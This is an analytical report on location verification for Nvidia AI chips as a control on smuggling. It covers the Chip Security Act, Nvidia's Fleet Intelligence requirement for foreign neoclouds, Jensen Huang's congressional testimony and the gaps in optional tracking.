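Trade groups that opposed the Chip Security Act warned Congress in a letter that its tracking requirements could "come at too great a cost," as Transformer reported. The published estimates contradict that warning if it refers to engineering and servers, at least for a company of Nvidia's size. But the groups may have meant sales lost to foreign customers' distrust. None of the estimates includes those losses, which could be far larger than all the other costs combined.

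The later figures from Avellar and Grunewald and from CSET are also untested. A law requiring timed checks could produce the first real figures if the operator had to publish its budget.

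## Whether Nvidia was expected to act, and what it did

A location check would cost little compared with the chips it covers, but a chipmaker that offered one could lose sales if foreign buyers distrusted hardware that reports its location. Researchers could therefore be right about the engineering and the price without knowing whether Nvidia would act. Nvidia released its software as a free option in May 2026, and by the end of November it had announced that some customers would have to use it.

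### What researchers asked of chipmakers

In its 2024 report, IAPS urged chipmakers to take the initiative on location verification and judged that the work would not be especially burdensome. The recommendation was not a forecast, so Nvidia's later conduct cannot prove it right or wrong. The judgment about the amount of work can be tested only by a company that builds the full timed check.

Other researchers proposed rewards. Burga's draft rule for the Institute for Progress would have let a buyer in a high-risk country import an extra 1,500 H100-equivalents a year without a license if the chips had certified security features. At $50,000 a chip, that would be about $75 million a year in sales to one buyer. IAPS later estimated that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million, so a chipmaker could have recovered that cost from a single customer. RAND's working paper explored exemptions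 that would have offered a similar incentive.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* described how chip owners could use location reports as evidence that they had not passed their chips to a restricted company, which would make it easier to comply with the rules. If enough customers wanted location reporting, chipmakers would have a reason to provide it.

Burga's proposed reward suggests doubt that firms would act without one, but it is not a prediction that they wouldn't. BIS never adopted the rule, so nobody knows how chipmakers would have responded to it.

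CAIS Action Fund came closer to predicting that chipmakers would do nothing unless a law forced them. It argued that they profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up. It also quoted David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable." This argument is weaker when demand exceeds supply, because Nvidia can then sell the same number of chips without the smugglers and loses much less by turning them away.

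Nvidia built and released its software before Congress passed any law. That contradicts the strongest version of the fund's argument, but it does not show what Nvidia would have done if nobody had proposed a law.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act also argued that location checks would increase sales. On March 20, 2026, the bill's two lead sponsors asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to start implementing some of its provisions. They wrote that new safeguards would help American companies "open new markets" (Sen. Tom Cotton's office, 2026). NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reported that six companies made a similar case in a letter to congressional leaders, saying they expected faster export approvals and larger deals. The companies disagreed with the semiconductor lobbying groups, which had warned that the requirements would hold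 the industry back.

### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" that smugglers were taking the company's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. Advertising a tool for catching smugglers would have been awkward while Nvidia held that position.

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois who had designed computer chips as a scientist, disagreed. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Foster said there were credible reports of large-scale smuggling, some of them not yet public. He planned a bill that would direct regulators to track chips and would stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Nvidia declined to comment.

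The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsored, did not include the second part. CAIS Action Fund quoted a clause that bars interpreting the act as requiring a kill switch or a "geofencing mechanism," which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The fund described this as an explicit ban on such features, but the quoted wording only limits what the government can demand under the act and does not forbid a chipmaker from building a kill switch.

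Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that Chinese officials had summoned Nvidia's representatives in late July 2025 to discuss American efforts on location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20, a chip that Washington had recently allowed Nvidia to sell in China. On August 5, a senior US official told Bloomberg that possible software or physical changes to chips were under discussion. That week, the Justice Department announced the arrest of two Chinese nationals in a smuggling case.

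Beijing had some reason to worry about where American policy might lead. In 2024, IAPS wrote that regulators might eventually be able to remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted places, once engineers had developed other control mechanisms. Foster had publicly proposed stopping chips from starting up. But both proposals were for future chips, and neither is evidence that the H20 contained a hidden tracker or kill switch.

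Nvidia responded with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It called such features permanent flaws and a gift to hackers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia was both assuring Beijing that its chips had no such features and asking Washington not to require them.

Nvidia did not rule out software, however. CAIS Action Fund quoted the company as writing that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors" and as describing software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop." The optional program that Reuters described that December, which estimated a chip's location, was therefore consistent with both statements and with Nvidia's opposition to tracking hardware.

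### The trade association's objection and Foster's account

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the Chip Security Act in a statement on March 3, 2026 (SIA, 2026). Its president, John Neuffer, said the association could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips. He called the features complex, costly and unproven, and warned that hasty legislation could undermine global trust in American semiconductors. He added that the association's members strongly opposed diversion and were committed to complying with export controls.

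Some other trade groups pointed out that many data centers are "air-gapped" (cut off from outside networks), so their chips could not answer a remote server. The Information Technology Industry Council said tracking could make American chip companies less competitive. Transformer described a related argument, that foreign governments might abandon American chips if they saw them as surveillance devices. The United States would then lose the worldwide reliance on its technology that the controls were partly meant to protect.

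The bill addresses the complaint about air-gapped sites by letting operators comply through on-site audits or certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips. The objection about trust is harder to answer because it depends on what foreign buyers believe. Publishing the source code may reassure an engineer at a cloud company, but not necessarily a government that distrusts Washington.

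In March 2026, it was fair to call the check "untested" at worldwide scale, but "potentially infeasible" was harder to defend, at least for Nvidia's chips, because someone had already run a timed check on H100s and Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that estimated a chip's location.

Foster later said that Nvidia representatives working with him on technical questions told him the company could implement the bill's safeguards. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this" and added that they never put anything in writing. MIT Technology Review published his account on November 12, 2026, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) summarized it. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to comment or to confirm his account.

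As the bill's sponsor, Foster benefits if people believe this account, but it is plausible because Nvidia had already said publicly that it could develop a software check. Foster understood Nvidia's representatives to be making a stronger claim in private, that the company could meet the bill's requirements.

It is unclear which requirements the representatives meant. The magazine described the bill's toughest option as a ping-based check that a GPU would have to respond to when it came online, but the bill also allows much weaker methods, including audits. If the representatives were agreeing to a ping-based check, their remark directly undercut the trade association's argument, but if they meant some form of software reporting, it added little to what Nvidia had already said in public.

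The association and Nvidia's representatives could also both have been right. Nvidia was speaking about its own products, while the association represents many companies whose chips may lack the necessary security features. According to Tom's Hardware, the proposed requirements could cover some high-end consumer GPUs. These are often in home computers that their owners switch off or disconnect, so a mandate might be easy to meet for a rack of Blackwell chips but difficult for a gaming card.

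Foster told MIT Technology Review he had not asked Nvidia why it was not adopting such tools voluntarily. He plans a stricter bill for the new year that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that license before the chip could connect. The bill would revive the licensing idea that the Chip Security Act left out, and it is much closer to what Beijing feared.

### From a free option to a condition

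When Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence in May 2026, customers who didn't use it lost only the monitoring it provided. Over the next six months, Nvidia checked its customers in Asia more closely, then began to require the software as a condition of doing business.

| Date in 2026 | What Nvidia did | Whom it affected |
|---|---|---|
| May 13 | Released Fleet Intelligence as an option | Anyone who chose to install it |
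| By July 14 | Reportedly cut its list of authorized customers and checked whether their businesses were genuine | Customers in Asia |
| By November 6 | Reportedly made registration with Fleet Intelligence a condition of official partner status | Cloud providers in Southeast Asia |
| By November 26 | Reportedly halted chip shipments | Buyers in Southeast Asia |
| November 30 | Announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence | All neoclouds outside the United States |

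Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* that Nvidia sent field inspectors and telephoned customers in July after pressure from Washington. These checks did not involve the software. They could expose a shell company, but they could not show where a chip went after a legitimate buyer received it.

The first known condition involving Fleet Intelligence appeared in early November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that computing providers in the region had to register with the service to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Providers could presumably still buy chips without that status, so the condition was weaker than requiring them to use the software.

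BIS announced its remote-access rule on November 16, and the next day Nvidia's board created a committee to oversee national security and export controls. Before the end of the month, CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026) relayed a report that the company had stopped sending chips to the region. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a report from The Information that neoclouds had to list their customers and each customer's computing needs before Nvidia would allocate any chips. Nvidia declined to comment on The Information's report and has not published the terms.

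Nvidia could impose these conditions without a law. Demand for its chips exceeds supply, so its choice of customers largely determines which neoclouds can grow. A neocloud that wants next year's chips has a strong reason to install Nvidia's free software. Nvidia has less power over a company that does not plan to buy again, and almost none over a smuggler who buys through someone else.

### What the November 30 announcement covers

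In its release, Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as a secure tool customers can use to verify "the identity and location of their products for BIS audits." It said it would require non-US neocloud providers to use the tool "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion." This was a clear change of message, since as late as November 12 MIT Technology Review had reported that Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

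Nvidia gave no start date. It also did not list the chips covered or say what would happen to a neocloud that refused, as Voltgrid News pointed out. Voltgrid News called the tool "a condition of buying," which is a reasonable interpretation but not Nvidia's wording. By early December, Nvidia had committed to imposing a requirement, but there was no public evidence that it had begun enforcement.

It is also unclear whether the requirement covers chips already installed. Nvidia applied it to providers rather than to new sales, so it could cover every Nvidia GPU a neocloud owns. If it applies only at purchase, hundreds of thousands of older chips could be exempt. Nvidia cannot easily force owners to install software on GPUs they have already bought, but it can refuse to supply more until they do.

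The word "non-US" appears to refer to the provider's nationality, so an American neocloud with a data center in Malaysia might not have to take part. Read literally, it would also include a neocloud in China that had bought chips legally under a US license. Requiring such companies to report their chips' locations could renew the dispute with Beijing that Nvidia tried to calm in 2025.

The requirement also weakens Nvidia's distinction between software its users control and hidden features. The neocloud would still install and run the agent, so the agent would not be a secret backdoor. But a company that must run the agent to get chips has much less control over it than one that can uninstall it freely.

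Some of Nvidia's business partners may accept location checks in return for easier exports. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped get sales approved. He also worried that new export rules could slow business with honest customers and vilify "an entire region." His answer supports the researchers who expected companies to accept this trade, although BIS has not promised easier exports.

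The November 30 requirement was part of a larger overhaul. Nvidia created a chief compliance officer post and a national security team, and said it would continue its own visits to check on chips after delivery. It also said it would apply the new remote-access rules worldwide and supported legislation to give them a firmer legal basis. Bloomberg described these changes as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

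### What Huang told Congress

Nvidia made the announcement one day before Huang was due to appear before Congress, as ABC News' *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance* (2026) noted. Lawmakers wanted to question him about Megaspeed, a Singapore importer of Nvidia hardware, which was under US investigation. They also planned to ask about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board had reportedly forced him to resign in mid-November and reinstated him 11 days later.

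House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1. He acknowledged that some of Nvidia's chips had reached China but maintained that the company had not known (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of such smuggling.

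In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling." He added that no company could stop smuggling alone and that Nvidia was committed to sharing information with the government. He did not give a start date for the new requirement or mention the Chip Security Act. Nvidia had endorsed remote-access legislation three days earlier, so his silence on a location mandate is notable, though it does not prove that the company opposed one.

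Huang also wrote that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. He said he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so, and that Nvidia would continue to investigate. He said he had never given Alice Huang sensitive information and had not believed she was an intelligence asset.

Huang's defense depends on what Nvidia knew, and location checks would give it more information. If the service reported a restricted chip in Shenzhen, Nvidia could no longer say it had no warning. A chipmaker might therefore avoid collecting such data, because having it creates a duty to respond. Lawmakers, by contrast, worried about too little oversight. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's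 Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting profits ahead of national security for years.

### Why Nvidia acted

Nvidia's commercial interests explain much of the software's first year. Fleet Intelligence mostly monitors GPU health, which data center operators have good reason to want regardless of smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that the location feature was an added benefit that also addressed political demands in Washington.

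Commercial interest explains the November requirement less well. Nvidia does not have to force customers to use a tool they want for their own purposes. It might gain from better data on failures, but that would be a reason to require the software everywhere, including at American neoclouds. Limiting the requirement to foreign neoclouds makes sense mainly as a response to diversion or to demands for action on it.

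The timing suggests that political pressure was decisive. The announcement came the day before Huang's first hearing and two weeks after the new BIS rule, while Congress was considering adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. But the timing does not show how much the threatened law contributed, because Nvidia also faced a federal investigation of a major customer, embarrassing news about its chief executive and an export rule that already applied. It might have announced the same requirement even if the Chip Security Act had never been proposed.

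Nvidia acted voluntarily, in that no law required the software. There is less evidence that it acted on its own initiative to stop smuggling. Until recently Huang denied there was evidence of a problem, and the company did not promote Fleet Intelligence as a solution until lawmakers were about to question him. Huang explains that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently," the company's place in geopolitics. That may be sincere, but it describes a change of mind in late 2026, a year after Nvidia first demonstrated the software.

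Nvidia most likely built a commercial monitoring tool, included or considered a location feature partly because Washington was asking for one, and made the tool compulsory under political pressure. The evidence that political pressure led Nvidia to make the tool compulsory is much stronger than the evidence that Washington's request was a reason for the location feature. Several facts that would help test this account are not yet public.

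| Evidence | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Plans for the location feature from before the Chip Security Act became public | Nvidia acted on its own initiative or for customers |
| Requests from customers for proof of location | A commercial product with a compliance use |
| Private demonstrations in 2025 mainly for officials and lawmakers | A response to the threatened law |
| Lobbying against the act while Nvidia promoted its own requirement | An attempt to avoid a stricter mandate |
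| Enforcement of the requirement after Congress drops the act | A lasting commitment, or pressure from other sources |

Some of this evidence may emerge. Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all documents related to the committee's inquiry, and a Republican senator has asked for Commerce Department letters that would show what the government had told the company. If Congress leaves the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill and Nvidia still sets a start date and withholds chips from neoclouds that do not comply, fear of that law will look like a weaker explanation.

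## What an optional software check leaves open

A smuggler can avoid an optional location check by not installing the software, and better engineering would not prevent this. Nvidia's November 2026 requirement for foreign neoclouds addresses the problem only for those buyers. Even if a chip's owner installs the software, the chip can end up serving a restricted user.

### What a silent chip reveals

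An invented example shows how much participation matters. Suppose a region has 10,000 restricted chips and smugglers have diverted 200 of them. Because the check is optional, honest holders enroll 60% of their chips and smugglers enroll 2% of theirs, perhaps through carelessness. Assume the check recognizes every enrolled chip that was diverted.

The system receives data from 5,880 legitimate chips and 4 diverted ones. It catches those 4, but the other 196 diverted chips send no data. Another 3,920 legitimate chips also send none, so only 4.8% of the 4,116 chips that send no data are diverted. An inspector who picked from those 4,116 at random would have to examine about 21 to find one diverted chip.

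If honest holders enroll 98% of their chips, the system still catches only 4 diverted chips, but just 196 honest chips are silent, the same as the number of silent diverted ones. An inspector would then have to examine only two silent chips, on average, to find a diverted one.

The general formula is:

*P* = *d*(1 − *s*) / [*d*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *h*)]

*P* is the probability that a silent chip is diverted, and *d* is the share of all chips that are diverted. Diverters enroll a share *s* of their chips, and honest holders enroll a share *h* of theirs. In the table, *d* and *s* are both fixed at 2%, and only *h* varies.

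| Honest chips enrolled | Silent honest chips | Silent diverted chips | Share of silent chips that are diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,820 | 196 | 2.2% |
| 60% | 3,920 | 196 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 980 | 196 | 16.7% |
| 98% | 196 | 196 | 50% |
| 99.5% | 49 | 196 | 80% |

A requirement can help investigators even if every smuggler ignores it, because once nearly all honest holders have enrolled, a chip that doesn't report its location becomes suspicious. Most of the benefit comes as enrollment nears 100%, since going from 10% to 60% makes a chip that doesn't report only slightly more suspicious.

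Some legitimately held chips will never report their location. If 5% of legitimately held chips were in air-gapped data centers, enrollment among them could not exceed 95%, and at most 29% of all non-reporting chips would be diverted ones. Inspectors, rather than the software, would have to account for the chips in air-gapped data centers.

A chip that does not report also gives no clue to where it is. An investigator would have to start with the sales record and ask the first buyer what happened to the chip.

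### How many chips the tool covers

Nvidia said in its November 30 release that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that the number is growing. The release didn't give the total number of GPUs in use, so, as Voltgrid News pointed out, readers can't calculate what share of Nvidia's fleet the software covers. For example, 100,000 GPUs would be 10% of a fleet of one million and 2% of a fleet of five million.

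The estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips that Tavenner cites gives a rough ceiling on the tool's coverage. If all of those chips were Nvidia's, still running and not enrolled, and there were no other unenrolled Nvidia chips, the tool would cover about 18% of the total (100,000 out of 550,000). The true share must be far lower, because most of Nvidia's chips went to lawful buyers, many of whom have not enrolled.

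Enrollment would have to be several times higher than any plausible figure before an investigator could learn much from a chip's failure to report. At the invented example's 10% enrollment, a chip that doesn't report is hardly more suspicious than one picked at random.

Nvidia also did not break the 100,000 figure down by country or chip generation. Most of the covered chips could be in Texas, in which case the total is little help in estimating coverage in Malaysia. The company did not define "covers" either, and the term could include older GPUs that the service monitors without any signed proof of their identity.

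### Buyers outside the neocloud requirement

The requirement should raise enrollment among foreign companies that rent out GPUs. It does not mention universities, banks, manufacturers or government agencies that buy chips for their own use, or the distributors and resellers that handle chips before anyone installs them.

The smuggling routes that C4ADS (2026) traced run partly through buyers that are not neoclouds, such as universities and traders that forward servers. The requirement might apply to the importer Megaspeed, depending on how Nvidia defines "neocloud".

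The software also covers only Nvidia's chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced semiconductors. Nvidia could not have detected such a scheme with software for its own customers.

Nvidia could extend the condition to resellers and all large buyers. Its new measures already affect resellers and other sales partners with business in Malaysia and Singapore, as Martin noted. The Chip Security Act would go further by attaching the requirement to the chip, whether the buyer is a neocloud or a university.

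### Who has to tell BIS

Suppose Fleet Intelligence showed that a Blackwell GPU registered to a Malaysian neocloud was connecting from Shenzhen. Nvidia has published no rule on who would review that result, how quickly, or whether anyone would have to report it to BIS. The company's release mentions "BIS audits", which suggests that the agency sees the data when it asks a customer for it. Voltgrid News found nothing in the release about sharing the data beyond audits.

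A neocloud that had illegally resold its chips would have no reason to volunteer the evidence. Nvidia has said it will share information with the government, but it also has a financial interest in its customers and could lose a customer if it made a mistaken report.

The Chip Security Act would create the missing duty by requiring exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use, according to CSIS. It may pass soon. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved adding three chip-export bills to the annual defense bill. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, since it was among the three candidates Newsroom America listed in November. Congress had not yet passed the package.

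To avoid the conflict of interest, CSET proposed that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers that time the chips' replies and the servers that report the results. Neither the chipmaker nor the chip's owner could then secretly omit an unfavorable result. Avellar and Grunewald also listed accredited outside auditors, along with BIS and exporters, as possible verifiers. In 2024, IAPS had left open who would run the checks.

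More reports would help only if someone could follow them up. Transformer judged that BIS's limited resources had made a crackdown on smuggling "almost impossible". A short list of likely diversions would save inspectors' time, but they would have even more to do if the list included thousands of chips that weren't reporting and hadn't been diverted. CSET argues for location checks largely because they could produce useful leads, which physical inspections would then investigate.

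Feldgoise told Tavenner that enforcement broadly aims to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings, since preventing all diversion would be impossible. Catching only a few diverted chips could therefore still be useful. In the invented example, if the 4 diverted chips that the system caught came from the same shipment as the other 196, their sales records might lead investigators to the whole scheme.

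### Where each chip is supposed to be

A chip's location is evidence of diversion only if someone knows where the chip is allowed to be. Suppose Nvidia's records show that a chip went to a company in Japan, and two years later it replies from Vietnam. The timing of the reply would be the same whether the Japanese company had sold the chip lawfully or a smuggler was moving it toward China.

Fleet Intelligence does not appear to keep the sales records that would show whether a chip was diverted. Nvidia knows about its own first sale, and the chip's current operator can supply a compute zone, but the documentation describes no register of the sales in between. An operator who bought a diverted chip could enroll it as if it were new.

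Some illegal transfers don't involve moving the chips. In Malaysia and the four other countries that BIS singled out in its November rule, many domestic transfers now also need a license. One company in Kuala Lumpur could sell a rack of GPUs to another without moving it from the building, and no location check, however precise, could detect the sale.

CSET's proposal to make a single entity responsible for tracking each chip's intended location would fill this gap. The entity could be the chip designer, BIS or a trusted third party. Chip designers have the serial numbers but often do not see later sales. BIS could legally demand the information but has few staff to maintain it. A third party would start without the serial numbers or the sales records.

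All three would need owners to report sales. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* examines a US requirement to register high-end AI chips and report each transfer. Smugglers would not register their purchases, but the last registered owner would have to explain why a chip was missing. As with enrollment, gaps in the register become more useful as more honest owners register their chips.

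BIS's new rule could supply some of the data. License applications for the five countries should show who is supposed to receive the chips, and exporters must report shipments that are exempt because the recipient has a US parent. BIS has not announced a plan to connect these records to Fleet Intelligence or any other location check.

CSET proposes a trial period in which companies could use any method that meets its four criteria. It judged that inventory tools don't meet them, and the documented parts of Fleet Intelligence look much like an inventory tool. For the service to qualify, Nvidia would probably have to show that it includes a secure timed check.

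### A flagged chip keeps running

The software has no kill switch, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) emphasized, so a chip would keep working even after its diversion was confirmed. A Chinese company that had bought smuggled GPUs could keep training models on them while investigators looked into the sale.

IAPS and CNAS both anticipated this gap in 2024, but the remedies they described were for future chips.

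For now, the penalties apply to companies and countries. In its remote-access rule, BIS threatened to blacklist foreign companies involved in evasion or temporarily cut off their exports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing. Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a customer, and it may have some power over chips it has already supplied. Faisal, citing The Information, reported that Nvidia can take chips back from a neocloud whose data center falls behind schedule. Nobody has reported a similar term for a failed location check.

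These penalties could deter a company that wants to keep buying American technology, but they would have much less effect on a shell company that has already closed or a buyer in China that never expected to deal with Nvidia directly.

There are good reasons not to let the software shut chips down yet. Nobody knows how often lawful chips would fail a timed check, and the chip in IAPS's Tokyo example passed only narrowly. If a failed check shut the chip down automatically, a slow internet connection could stop an honest owner's work, whereas if the system only reported the failure, the owner would just have to answer some questions.

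AI Frontiers reported that critics of location checks compare them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for encryption hardware with a built-in back door. The comparison is weak for software that an owner knowingly installs and that only reports on a chip. An off switch would make the comparison stronger if it let someone in the United States turn off a foreign company's computers.

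### Chips already sold

Most of the chips smuggled in 2024 were probably Hopper or older, because Blackwell only began reaching customers late that year. Fleet Intelligence has no signed proof of identity for those generations.

Owners of smuggled chips have no reason to install the optional software. A new requirement for neoclouds will not recover chips already in China, but it might make future purchases harder. That matters because AI companies keep needing more computing power, and older chips lose value as faster ones appear.

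Inspectors can examine chips of any generation, so they could cover some of the older stock where they have access. A timed check could also cover some of it if Nvidia or another company turned the H100 prototype into a product. Both methods would require the owner's cooperation, and BIS cannot send inspectors into a Chinese data center whenever it likes.

### Lawful chips and restricted users

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting time on GPUs in Malaysia and sending its work over the internet. Those chips would pass even a perfect location check, because they are where their owner said they would be.

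A ping can help verify only a chip's location, which is one of three kinds of verification that Avellar and Grunewald distinguish. End-location verification shows whether a chip has stayed in an authorized place, end-user verification shows whether the companies that buy or rent computing power are legitimate, and end-use verification shows whether anyone is using that power for a prohibited purpose.

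Fleet Intelligence collects some information about use, such as how busy each part of a GPU is. These readings could show that a chip was running hard all week but would not identify the customer or the task. CAIS Action Fund presents this limit as an advantage of timed checks, saying the software would not let anyone see what models a chip was training or what data it was processing. That is a good answer to customers worried about privacy, but it also means a restricted company could train a model on a verified chip.

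Mollman reported that lawmakers' concerns at Huang's Senate hearing included Chinese companies that obtain chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia and those that use computing power remotely. Location checks address only the first concern.

BIS (2026) said its November rule aims to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Under the rule, suppliers need a license when they know that chips will go to a data center serving restricted companies above the cutoff. BIS will review applications case by case.

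That cutoff, about 760 H100s, can apply to several sites combined. Morrison Foerster explains that "linked data centers" count together if they share resources and work as a unified whole. A cloud company that rented Chinese customers 400 H100s at each of two linked sites would therefore need a license, although neither site would reach the cutoff alone.

The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data center bought chips for local customers and started renting them to a Chinese company two years later, it would need a license then. Providers that were already above the cutoff have until February 17, 2027 to get one, or they may face restrictions on future exports. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

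Enforcing this depends on customer records. Data centers and exporters have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and Nvidia reportedly asks neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates chips. A list can still be misleading if a Chinese company rents through a front company elsewhere. What the supplier knew is also central to the rule, so BIS may have trouble proving that a cloud company violated it if the company asked few questions.

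Location data can still help a little. An auditor reviewing a neocloud's rental contracts needs to know how many GPUs the company has and where they are, and a signed inventory would make it harder for the company to hide a second data center. The auditor would then have to match the GPUs to contracts, payments and customers.

### Proving which chip replied

The software also leaves a security gap for chips whose owners do enroll. A signed reply is good evidence only while the private key stays inside the chip, and someone who has the chip may be able to extract the key.

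CNAS and IAPS both recognized the danger in their 2024 forecasts. CNAS warned about attackers with physical access. IAPS examined attempts to manipulate the timing of replies and treated security against motivated opponents as a requirement for a full system. More recently, Voltgrid News relayed a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposed in 2026 that the verifier should identify a GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key, so there would be no key to extract. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between any two chips, even if they have the same design. If those differences affect something that a verifier can measure, the result can serve as a fingerprint.

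*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) cites a 2020 paper by Forlin and colleagues that used a GPU's pattern of errors to identify it. Tee and Happel applied fingerprinting to location checks and built a proof of concept. In small-scale tests, it recognized previously measured GPUs with up to 100% accuracy.

This is encouraging, but "up to 100%" is the best result, and telling a few chips apart is much easier than telling millions apart. If any two GPUs had a 1 in 10,000 chance of having fingerprints too similar to distinguish, a test of 20 GPUs (190 possible pairs) would have about a 2% chance of even one mix-up. Among a million GPUs, each chip would be indistinguishable from about 100 others.

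The task is easier if the chip first reports its serial number, because the verifier can then compare the new measurement with one stored fingerprint instead of a million. The fingerprint would still have to stay recognizable as the chip aged, changed temperature and received new firmware. Someone would also have to measure each chip before it was sold, or find a trustworthy way to measure those already in use.

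A fingerprint would replace only the proof of identity, so the verifier would still need a timed reply to narrow down where the chip could be and a record of where it was supposed to be. Fingerprinting might eventually help with older GPUs, since it does not depend on the attestation features that Fleet Intelligence uses on Blackwell. Nvidia has not announced plans to try it.

Imperfect security can still be useful if it raises a smuggler's costs. If defeating the check cost $5,000 for each $50,000 chip, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to spend another $50 million and find skilled people, who might talk or get caught. The check would be a much smaller obstacle if the smuggler could pay once for a method that worked on every chip.

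### The case against tracking chips

Some critics would leave these gaps open because they think tracking is the wrong approach. Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist in Washington, wrote *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* soon after Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. Hoefer argued that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale, would create new security risks and would mostly burden honest American companies.

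Hoefer's best argument is that a GPU's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. A GPU in Singapore would have the same coordinates whether it was running cloud services for an American company or belonged to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The BIS rule on remote access supports this argument, since the agency decided that controls on physical shipments were not enough.

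The H100 prototype weakens the claim about feasibility, but that claim was about real-time tracking. Occasionally checking that a chip is still outside China is much easier.

Hoefer was right that a tracking system could become a target. A database of the world's largest AI chip clusters would interest spies and saboteurs, and CSET's proposal to put responsibility in one place would make that database more complete. CAIS Action Fund replies that companies such as Nvidia already collect more invasive operational data about their customers than the act would require them to report. This weakens the privacy objection, but an attacker might still find one central record more useful than scattered company files. Any third-party operator would need strong security.

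The argument about burdens applies especially well to an optional check, because honest companies would install the software and answer questions about false alarms, while most smugglers would not install it. The invented example shows that this burden also has a possible benefit, since a chip that doesn't report is more suspicious when honest holders have enrolled theirs. Whether the burden is fair depends on how much work enrollment takes and how often lawful chips fail the check, and neither figure is public.

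Hoefer preferred closer vetting of customers, more oversight of resellers, better monitoring of cloud services and diplomacy with countries along smuggling routes. Several of these measures would help with problems that a location check cannot address, particularly front companies and remote rental. But a buyer can pass every background check and resell the chips a month later. A location check could help fill that gap by giving investigators a reason to return to a customer that had looked legitimate at the time of sale.
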